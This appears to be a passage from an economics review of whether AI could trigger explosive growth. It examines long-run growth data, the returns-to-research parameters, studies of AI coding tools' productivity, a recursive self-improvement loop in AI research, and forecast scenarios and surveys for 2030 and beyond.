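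Even if Davidson is right about the loop, Roodman's B would not carry over to AI. Its value reflects how many people a harvest could feed, how long children took to grow up and how slowly ideas travelled, and none of these applies to a data centre. The equation also assumes that the loop is already operating, so its date of 2047 is not evidence of when AI might restart it. Davidson gives more weight to the steady record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the accelerating record over longer periods. Evidence that money can buy research labour, whenever it appears, would be a better reason than the length of the forecast to switch from the steady record to the accelerating one.

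### How good the early data are

The three long-run fits share most of their early data, so they do not independently confirm one another. Kremer took his population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's figures to build a series for world output, and Hanson used DeLong's series with different population figures for the earliest dates. Roodman combined McEvedy and Jones's figures with income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Maddison also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones before 1500. It found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, DeLong's and the one that Maddison began.

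McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of income are even less reliable. DeLong noticed that income per person and population growth rose together between the early 19th century and the Second World War, and used that relationship to infer incomes back to one million BCE. Roodman points out that this applies a pattern from a time when people were escaping subsistence to a time when they were not. By DeLong's method, average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453.

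Roodman's substitute also has problems. To fill gaps before 1500, he assumes income moved in the same direction as population. Average income in his series therefore falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European survivors of the Black Death became richer. He gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, based on a climate database that puts the margin of error for population at 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1 and 25% in 1700.

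None of this casts much doubt on the acceleration itself. Even if the population figures for 10,000 BCE and the year 1 (4 million and 170 million) were each wrong by a factor of two in either direction, average growth between those dates would still be between about 0.02% and 0.05% a year, far below anything in the 20th century. But the errors do matter for the shape of the curve, because with so few reliable points, the data can hardly distinguish Roodman's smooth acceleration from Hanson's sequence of modes, and the two imply different futures.

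### What the long-run fits miss

A close fit to the long record is also easier to get than it seems. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation in world output between the years 1 and 1973:

output = 227,906 / (1987 − year)

with output in billions of dollars. This curve reaches infinity in 1987. The paper prefers a slightly different curve that fits even better, and it too stops at 1973.

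Roodman tested his own model by fitting it only to data up to a given date and using it to predict the next observation, and he repeated this for 14 dates. If the model were right, the actual values should fall evenly across the predicted range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and the four values since 1990 were all in the low part of that range. Roodman wrote in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that recent growth has been "slower and steadier than the model predicts from previous history". He also concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past, which a single smooth equation can't represent.

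The recent failure looks minor on a chart that covers 12,000 years, but larger when we count doublings of world output instead of years. In Roodman's data, output has doubled about 15 and a half times since 10,000 BCE. The last three doublings have come since the early 1960s, when growth was supposed to accelerate most but instead slowed.

It also makes the projected date too early. If we ignore the small terms, an economy that follows Roodman's equation grows at a yearly rate of 1/(B × years left before the explosion). For 2019 that is 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. If the equation starts from 6.5%, growth reaches 30% in about 2041. Starting from 3.7% delays this to about 2062, and starting from 2%, the growth rate of the richest countries, to about 2104.

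One could instead fit a curve in which growth rises to a peak in the 1960s and then declines, which would match recent decades better. But part of that decline comes from slower population growth. Projecting the decline forward assumes that the number of people will keep limiting the number of researchers, which may not hold if AI can do research.

### Whether the industrial economy was ever in balance

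The period of steady growth has better data, but growth may have been steady partly by accident. Jones divided US growth in output per person since 1950 into its sources, using a model in which only population growth can sustain growth forever.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it must stop, if it must |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People cannot spend ever more of their lives in school |
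| Rising share of people in work | 0.2 | It cannot pass 100% |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 | At best, nothing is left to correct |
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 | It cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts as long as population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Some of the temporary sources of growth were large. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and the share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62% after 1950, mostly because more women took jobs. If all four temporary trends stopped and population kept growing at 1% a year, growth would gradually fall to about 0.3% a year.

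Jones calls these back-of-the-envelope figures. Jones bases the 0.3 points for better allocation on a study of declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, but another study found that allocation within manufacturing had got worse. The split between research and population depends on r itself. Jones attributes 1 point of growth to new ideas and assumes that r is a third, so research input must have grown by 3% a year, with 1 point from a larger labour force and 2 points from a rising share of people in research. If r were 0.5, research input would have needed to grow by only 2% a year, and population growth would account for 0.5 points instead of 0.3. The accounting therefore can't be used as an independent check on r.

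A calibration can still be valid when the growth it uses came from temporary sources. The formula for balanced growth requires research input to have grown at a constant rate for long enough, even if that growth could not have continued forever. How long is enough depends on β. Jones calculates that if technology is growing at 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate when β is 3, but 203 years when β is 0.2.

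Suppose research input has always grown by 1% a year, then grows by 3% a year for 70 years, and the true r is one third. An economist who divides the average growth of technology over those 70 years by the growth of research input will get an r of about 0.19 if λ is 1 and β is 3, but only 0.12 if λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3. The economist would need to know β to judge whether the data were close enough to balance, but needs the data to estimate β. The estimate of r can also be too high, if technology growth starts above its long-run rate and drifts down.

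Roodman finds it odd that growth was steady at all. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at around 1.7%. In Jones's account, more schooling and more research offset the slower population growth, but the theory does not require them to have done so by the right amount. Roodman therefore does not rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from the longer acceleration. Jones's accounting instead implies a slowdown, unless AI or a new supply of human researchers prevents it. There are already some signs of a slowdown, as schooling has levelled off since the 1990s and productivity growth has been lower since about 2003. If AI does raise growth, its effect may at first only cancel this decline, which would make it hard to see in the national figures.

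## What AI-assisted research and production show so far

If AI is changing the link between effort and output, the change should appear first in software development, because programmers adopted AI tools early and the systems they work in record every change they make. Programmers submit finished changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the shared code. The number of pull requests is therefore a convenient but crude measure of output.

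### A company that asked its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

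The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have had other causes, such as the target itself. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimated that AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first, and by about 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026.

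Even the smaller figure may be too high, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and those who were already getting more done may have used it more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started using AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

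Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests that added features or fixed bugs increased faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a figure that is not clearly different from zero. This difference may help explain why other studies disagree. He and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made people 21 to 56% faster at isolated tasks, and one in which it made experienced developers 19% slower on established open-source projects. Short studies also miss gains that take months to build up.

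Output per developer rose partly because the company added another input. Its monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If a developer cost the company $15,000 a month, total spending per developer rose by only about 5%. A forecast of pull requests based on the number of developers, or even on total spending, would therefore have been far too low. In the growth equation, however, this is a rise in the input R, and it doesn't show whether λ or β is different for AI.

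The company could handle so many more pull requests only because it changed how it reviewed them. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. With the old review rules and the old workload per reviewer, the number of pull requests could have risen only 1.5-fold.

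The company got past this bottleneck by having machines do part of the reviewing, which raised f, the automated share. Code quality may have suffered. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies are so keen on AI or spend so freely on it.

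### From lines of code to software that people use

A merged pull request is only a step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect through the later steps, using data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

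The study covered autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
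| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The two groups' trends did not differ before adoption, which supports the comparison. But people may try a new tool just as they begin a busy period, and matching on past activity can't fully correct for that.

The gains seem to shrink further once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues also collected data from four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracts hardly any users. The data do not show whether this is because the additional apps are poor or because people need time to discover them. Something similar may have happened with books. Demirer and colleagues cite a study which found that AI tripled the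 number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the people at the later stages, who still have to review the code, combine it and prepare releases. From their data they estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. To see how this works, suppose that software passes through three stages and that each gives equal weight to human effort and to what the previous stage delivers. If human effort stays the same and x is the increase in what arrives, then

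output of the stage = (½ x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Increase in code | σ | After stage one | After stage two | After stage three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 times | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 10 times | 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 32 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

When σ is 0.25, ten times as much code leads to 5% more finished software, and so does a thousand times as much. Gains also shrink from stage to stage when σ is 1, so shrinking gains alone don't prove that σ is low. The sign of a low σ is that adding more code eventually stops increasing the amount of finished software.

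The results for individual tools do not clearly show this. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. In both cases, each doubling of code came with about 6% more releases. If σ is 0.25, the agents must also have helped with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues find that their estimates fit this explanation. However, the value of σ then depends on which stages the model allows each tool to affect.

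Bottlenecks may not explain all of the gap between code and releases. If AI uses more lines than a person would for the same function, 17 times as many lines represents less than 17 times as much work. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. Finishing a product takes longer than saving a set of changes, so some of the effect may not have shown up in releases yet. App use could have stayed flat even if the apps got better, because people have only so many hours to spend on them.

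Gains of this size would barely show up in national productivity statistics. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so if every developer produced 30% more software of the same value, GDP would rise by about 0.6%. Spread over the four years since the first of these tools came out, that is about 0.15 percentage points a year, much less than productivity growth usually varies from year to year.

### The feedback loop in AI research

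For long-run growth, it matters more whether AI speeds up research, especially research on AI itself. Laboratories have mainly reported how much they use AI. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own calculation that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. OpenAI's research labour would have roughly quadrupled if a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a person's, and grown by about 30% if it were worth a tenth as much. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew and that people still direct the work. The figure measures an input to research, so it can't show how much faster research became.

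*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to estimate the effect on progress. It measures software by algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computing power that Erdil and colleagues also measured for chess programs. By one measure, algorithmic progress had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 as of 2026.

The model divides the feedback loop between AI and software research into separate steps. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises capability by c%, and that a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by e%. The original improvement then adds c × e% to research effort, and software eventually improves by a further r × c × e%. Progress accelerates without any more people or computing power if

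r × c × e > 1

The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. The condition resembles the one Davidson and colleagues derived for software research, with c × e in place of the automated share f. An AI laboratory could measure c and e directly, without listing every research task.

To estimate r, the paper adds up human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into a single total, research effort. It assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate whichever of these inputs grows, so that an r estimated from the past can be applied to research by AI. The calibration therefore does not test whether returns to research are the same for AI as for people.

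The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It calculates that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, it estimates that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain needed for the loop to sustain itself.

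An effect of 9% implies a loop strength (r × c × e) of about 0.6. This is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it still speeds up progress. A 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If staff and computing power keep growing at the same rates, software will in the long run improve 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. With a loop strength of 0.8, it would improve five times as fast.

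The 9% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. It could be too high if engineers are reporting how much faster they write code, since in Demirer and colleagues' data commits rose 180% but releases rose only 30%. If gains in AI research shrink in the same proportion, the figure falls from 9% per point to about 2%. But the paper also finds that the effect has been growing, so an average over the whole period understates its current size.

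The 15% threshold is also uncertain. With c and e unchanged, the loop would already sustain itself if r were about 1.6 times as high as the paper assumes, and estimates of r for software differ by much more than that. Laboratories could narrow the range by publishing how fast their research effort has grown. When the paper was written, no figures were available on how much they spend running AI to help with research. The calibration also leaves out the economic loop, in which income from better AI pays for more chips. Including it would lower the threshold.

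In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They describe several shortages, including of data, chips and experiments, that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not spread to the rest of the economy. For many changes to training software, a quick test shows whether the program runs faster, but most jobs offer no such test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. If a lack of suitable data held back the broad capabilities, software for training AI could improve faster and faster while output hardly changed. Measures of how much AI helps engineers at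 AI companies would then be a poor guide to GDP.

### How long an observer would have to wait

Another approach is to watch progress until it visibly accelerates. Li and colleagues calculated how long this would take in a model where ideas arrive one at a time, at random, and each improves AI by the same percentage. If better AI also finds ideas faster, the average wait gets shorter with each idea, and capability in the model becomes infinite after a finite but unpredictable time.

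Li and colleagues take their parameters from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and capability doubling about every 4.5 months at first. A λ above 1 means that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Li and colleagues present their results as illustrations, not forecasts.

The observer in the test has to decide whether ideas are arriving at a constant average rate, which produces steady exponential growth, or at a rate that rises with each idea. A few short waits between ideas could be luck, so the observer must collect enough ideas to keep the risk of error at or below 5%, whichever explanation is true. The table shows what happens if progress is accelerating.

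| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average wait, months | Average time left before the explosion, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can detect the acceleration sooner when progress comes from many small ideas, because good and bad luck average out. If each idea adds 1% to AI's capability, the observer can detect the acceleration once AI is about 3.6 times as capable as at the start and ideas are arriving 66% faster. If each idea doubles capability, the observer can't detect it until AI is 512 times as capable and ideas are arriving 11 times as fast.

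Weaker feedback takes longer to detect. If each idea raises the arrival rate by a small fraction s, then

ideas needed ≈ 3.2 / s^(2/3)

In the first row of the table, s is about 0.0039. Halving s raises the number of ideas needed from 130 to about 205 and the average wait from 6.6 months to about 11 months. The wait also grows in proportion to the initial doubling time. If technology doubled every 35 years at first, as US output per person does, the average wait in the first row would be about 51 years instead of 6.6 months. Anyone looking for acceleration in national statistics would therefore have to wait far longer than someone studying AI software.

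The test is also easier than a real observer's task, because a real observer would not know how fast ideas arrived at the start or exactly how much each one should speed up the next. Li and colleagues suggest that an unknown starting rate would raise the number of ideas needed by a factor of about 1.6, but they haven't proved it. If the feedback might be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough. Li and colleagues also assume that any acceleration began with the first idea and that the observer decides only once. An observer who checked again after every new idea would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

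The model also assumes that its observer sees each idea as soon as it arrives, but in practice it is hard to say what counts as an idea. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI model, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Some of the remaining manuscripts report closely related results, and not all have computer-checked proofs, so it is much easier to count them than to judge their value, as it is with pull requests.

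The test also assumes that each idea speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory may have to train a new model first, which can take months. Li and colleagues show that, in their model, any fixed delay keeps capability finite at every date, in line with Ord's argument about the minimum time for one round of feedback. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, capability would still grow so fast that the total number of times it had doubled would itself double about every six months.

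Observers can measure the feedback loop directly as well as track the growth curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that AI companies publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. If companies published these figures regularly, outsiders could see whether the loop was approaching the threshold before progress visibly accelerated.

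## What uncertain parameters do to forecasts of explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set the economy-wide return to research, r, at 0.32, and Jones and Tonetti set it at one third. Despite these practically identical values, their forecasts are decades apart. In the first paper, automating 20% of every activity leads to a singularity in nine years. In the second, if machines keep improving at their historical rate, the economy grows by only 2.2% in 2040. Even if every machine improved as fast as those in the computer industry, income would take about forty years to become infinite.

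### Where the two forecasts part

One reason for the gap is that Davidson and colleagues model the returns to software and hardware research separately. For growth to explode in their model, the weighted sum of the automated shares must exceed 1. The weights are 1 for production, 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and 0.53 for general research. Without software and hardware, the weights add up to 1.53 instead of 7.53, and the share of tasks that AI must automate in every activity rises from 13% to 65%. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so their model has no separate sector where progress is as fast as in chips.

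Fast sectors also start from higher growth rates, which brings the date forward. Jones and Tonetti give a rough rule for an economy that is going to explode:

years until output is infinite = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth)

Φ measures the strength of the feedback from output to research and back to output. In the version fitted to the computer industry, Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2%. The rule then gives 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation. With the same Φ, an economy that started out growing at 2% a year would take 47 years, and a technology that started at 35% a year, the historical rate for chip density, would take about three.

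The two papers also differ on σ and on the pace of automation. Davidson and colleagues set σ at 1 and let automation jump to its new level at once. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, and in the version fitted to private business, machines at first take on 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating 20% of human tasks takes 13 years. With σ at 0.3, even unlimited AI on that 20% could raise total labour input by at most 38%, whereas with σ at 1 the increase has no limit.

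These choices interact, so nobody can divide the gap neatly among them. σ probably matters most, because at σ = 0.3 a single jump to partial automation could not sustain explosive growth, however high the returns to research.

### Changing the returns in the explosion condition

The table shows how Davidson and colleagues' thresholds change if one of the returns they use is wrong. The figures are calculated from their condition, with σ still at 1.

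| Assumption | Automated share needed, all four activities | Automated share needed, software and hardware research only |
|---|---|---|
| Their values | 13% | 17% |
| Hardware return of 2.5 instead of 5 | 20% | 29% |
| Hardware return of 1 | 28% | 50% |
| Software return of 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 18% |
| General research return of 0.16 instead of 0.32 | 14% | 17% |

Halving the economy-wide r, which economists have studied most, hardly changes the thresholds, while halving the return to hardware research raises the first threshold by half. Research on whether a small automated share is enough should therefore examine chips before TFP.

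For software research alone, the threshold is 1 divided by the return on that research. At a return of 1.2, AI must do 83% of the research, and at 1.8 only 56%. If the return is below 1, even full automation is not enough. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, with 0.83 for chess programs and 1.25 in *GATE*.

Whether the software return exceeds 1 matters less once AI also automates a little of the other three activities. If the return is 0.83, fully automating software research brings the sum to 0.83, and automating 2.6% of each of the other activities raises it to 1. If the return is 0.5, 7.7% of each must be automated. A forecast of explosive growth from software alone is therefore much more fragile than one in which automation of software research leads and automation of other work follows some way behind.

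Even when r is well above the threshold for explosive growth, the predicted date is sensitive to r and λ. Suppose that AI does all software research, the number of chips is fixed, and software efficiency at first improves by 70% a year, as in *GATE*. If λ is 1, efficiency becomes infinite after about 11 years when r is 1.2, and after about four years when r is 1.8. If λ is 0.4, the value in *GATE*, it takes about 28 years and 11 years for the same two values of r.

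### Φ and the long-run growth rate

In Jones and Tonetti's model, Φ does the job of Davidson and colleagues' weighted sum. It is the percentage by which output eventually rises again after a 1% rise in output has gone once around the loop:

Φ = r × (w + m × s/(1−s))

Here w and m are the percentages by which a 1% rise in the stock of ideas improves workers and machines at their tasks, and s is capital's share of income in the long run. The loop has three steps:

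- A 1% rise in output pays for 1% more research, which eventually adds r%, or a third of a percent, to the stock of ideas.
- A 1% rise in ideas makes workers 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better, in the version fitted to private business.
- Capital's share settles at about 36%, so s/(1−s) is 0.57. This factor allows for the limited share of costs that goes to machines and for the extra machines that people buy with the extra output. Each 1% rise in ideas therefore raises output by 0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57, or about 2.86%.

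A third of 2.86 is 0.95. In the version fitted to computers, ideas improve machines by 9.96% instead of 4.13%, and Φ is 2.06.

Now let output per person grow at a steady rate g and population at a rate n. Total output and research spending then grow at g + n, and the loop turns this into growth of output per person:

g = Φ × (g + n), so g = Φn/(1−Φ)

If population grows 1% a year, a Φ of 0.90 gives long-run growth of 9% a year, 0.95 gives 19%, and 0.97 gives 32%, which counts as explosive. If Φ is 1 or more, growth has no steady rate and accelerates without limit. With population growth of only a third of a percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 would give about 6% instead of 19%.

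Small errors in r can therefore have very large effects. The next table varies r and holds everything else in the private business version fixed. The values 0.26 and 0.41 come from the earlier corrections for better use of resources and for researchers' falling ability.

| r | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 3% |
| 0.32 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | No steady rate |
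| 0.41 | 1.17 | No steady rate |

Replacing one third with Davidson and colleagues' 0.32 nearly halves long-run growth. But the table exaggerates this sensitivity, because an economist who changed r would normally refit the rest of the model. The data show only that machines improved by about 4% a year while output grew by 3%. If r were 0.41 and the economy had been on a balanced growth path, ideas must have grown faster than the model assumes, and each 1% increase in ideas must have improved machines by less. Refitting the model would bring Φ back to 0.95.

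Jones and Tonetti's approximation of Φ from the data therefore leaves out r. It adds workers' improvement to the automation rate/(1−σ), as in their explosion rule, and divides the sum by output growth. For private business, this gives about 1 when σ is 0.3. Refitting does not similarly protect against an error in σ. If σ is 0.5, the approximation rises to 1.3 and growth explodes. If σ is 0.1, it falls to 0.8, which implies long-run growth of about 4%. If σ stays at 0.3 but the automation rate is half as high, Φ is 0.57 and long-run growth is only 1.3%.

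Refitting the model to a σ of 0.5 would raise Φ further. The estimate from the historical accounts of the machines' lead over workers would rise from 3.6 to 6.2 points a year. If capital's share still settled at 36%, Φ would be about 1.4. So the long-run forecast depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks, both of which are uncertain.

### Why the next few decades look alike anyway

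An economy with a Φ of 0.95 and one with a Φ of 1.05 have completely different futures, but it takes a very long time to tell them apart. A simplified version of the model shows why. If λ is 1 and capital keeps pace with output, the growth rate itself rises each year by a proportion equal to

n − growth × (1−Φ)/Φ

Suppose output per person grows by 2% a year and population by 1%. With Φ at 0.95, the second term, which contains Φ, is about 0.1%, so the growth rate rises by 0.9% of itself, from 2% to 2.018%. With Φ at 1.05, the second term changes sign, and the growth rate rises to 2.022%. Because this term is multiplied by growth, it stays small while growth is low and determines the outcome only after growth has become fast.

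The table follows the simplified equation from the same start.

| Φ | Growth after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9% a year |
| 0.95 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 19% a year |
| 1.05 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% | Infinite output after about 244 years |
| 1.30 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 26% | Infinite output after about 115 years |

After 20 years, the first and last rows differ by 0.4 percentage points, and a recession or an oil shock could easily hide that difference. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation accelerates even more slowly, partly because other sources of TFP growth are negative at first. Their results are therefore much more robust for the next few decades than for the distant future, provided that automation starts at its historical pace.

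The version of the model fitted to computers gives much higher growth from the first year, because in that version machines everywhere are already improving faster. A forecast of the next twenty years therefore depends mainly on how quickly AI moves into new tasks and how much it improves performance on them.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, one author from each of the rival papers, have since worked on a joint model that focuses on those quantities. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. They set σ at 0.5, between the values in the two earlier papers, and r at 0.35. They say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

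| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
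| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

i-SCOOP's *how ai could shape economic growth in 2030 according to anthropic* puts 2030 GDP at about $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* puts it at about $36.3 trillion in the substantial one. The technical paper gives GDP only as an index, and scaling by that index gives about $44.4 trillion for the extreme scenario.

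The model's starting point is based partly on measurements. Cognitive occupations, the only ones that AI affects in the model, employ 62% of US workers. Korinek and colleagues estimate, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. These firms use AI for only some of their work, so the researchers made a judgement that 10% of the work on affected tasks is done with AI. The values in the top half of the table are all assumptions, although the researchers kept them within the range of published studies where they could.

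To a first approximation, the gain in TFP is the product of labour's share of income, the share of tasks affected, the share of work that uses AI and the (logarithmic) productivity gain. Between the modest and the extreme scenario, the last three rise by factors of 2.5, 3 and 2.7. None of these differences looks outlandish, but together they make the TFP gain about 20 times as large. σ does not appear in this approximation because the paper takes the cost saving on each task as given and does not model what happens when AI's productivity rises without limit.

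Returns to research also make little difference by 2030. In the extreme scenario, higher GDP funds much more research, but the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. The same increase in research would eventually enlarge the stock by about 10%, but that would take decades. Halving β, which doubles r, would still leave the gain by 2030 at about 0.6%. The 15.4% growth therefore comes almost entirely from AI taking over existing work.

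The scenarios also cannot be used to settle the argument about explosive growth, because the model has no loop in which AI research produces better AI. Any such improvement has to be included in the assumed productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot generate a singularity or an explosive acceleration driven by research, and that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is likely to be a lower bound. They also leave out robots and end their scenarios in 2030. Growth of 15.4% is about half the rate that counts as explosive, and the model does not show whether growth would rise or fall after 2030.

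The results also depend heavily on how much investment rises when AI makes it more profitable. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. They did not estimate this response themselves, but took half of a long-run estimate from earlier work. If the response is 1% instead of 3%, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9% lower. With unlimited capital at the normal return, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher. Uncertainty about investment therefore affects who gains from AI even more than it affects growth.

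Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions and see the results. Almost all of the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how rapidly capabilities improve, how rapidly firms adopt them and how large the productivity gains are. The model multiplies these three quantities, and all of them should become visible well before any acceleration in GDP. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

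### What forecasters expect if AI progresses fast

Economists who don't start from a model expect much less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Ezra Karger, Basil Halperin and many others, reports a survey conducted between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. According to beSpacific's post of the same title, the participants were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

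In the survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, a little above the usual baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast and surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that in this scenario they expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, with TFP growth rising from 1% to 2% and then 2.5%.

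These forecasts are much lower than the models'. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, growth of 3.3% falls between the modest case, in which AI does 4% of the economy's work, and the substantial case, in which it does 12%. Yet the survey question was about AI that can do most work better than people. The forecasts are consistent with such AI only if firms adopt it very slowly or find that it adds little where they use it.

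The economists' answers fit the ordinary growth equation. With capital earning a third of income, TFP growth of 2.5% supports growth of 3.75% in output per worker. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 63% to 55% by 2050, which subtracts roughly 0.5 percentage points a year. If the adult population grows by 0.3% a year, total growth comes to about 3.5%, which is their forecast. Medians from separate questions need not add up like this, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the typical economist in the survey thinks of AI as a source of faster TFP growth rather than as workers that firms can build.

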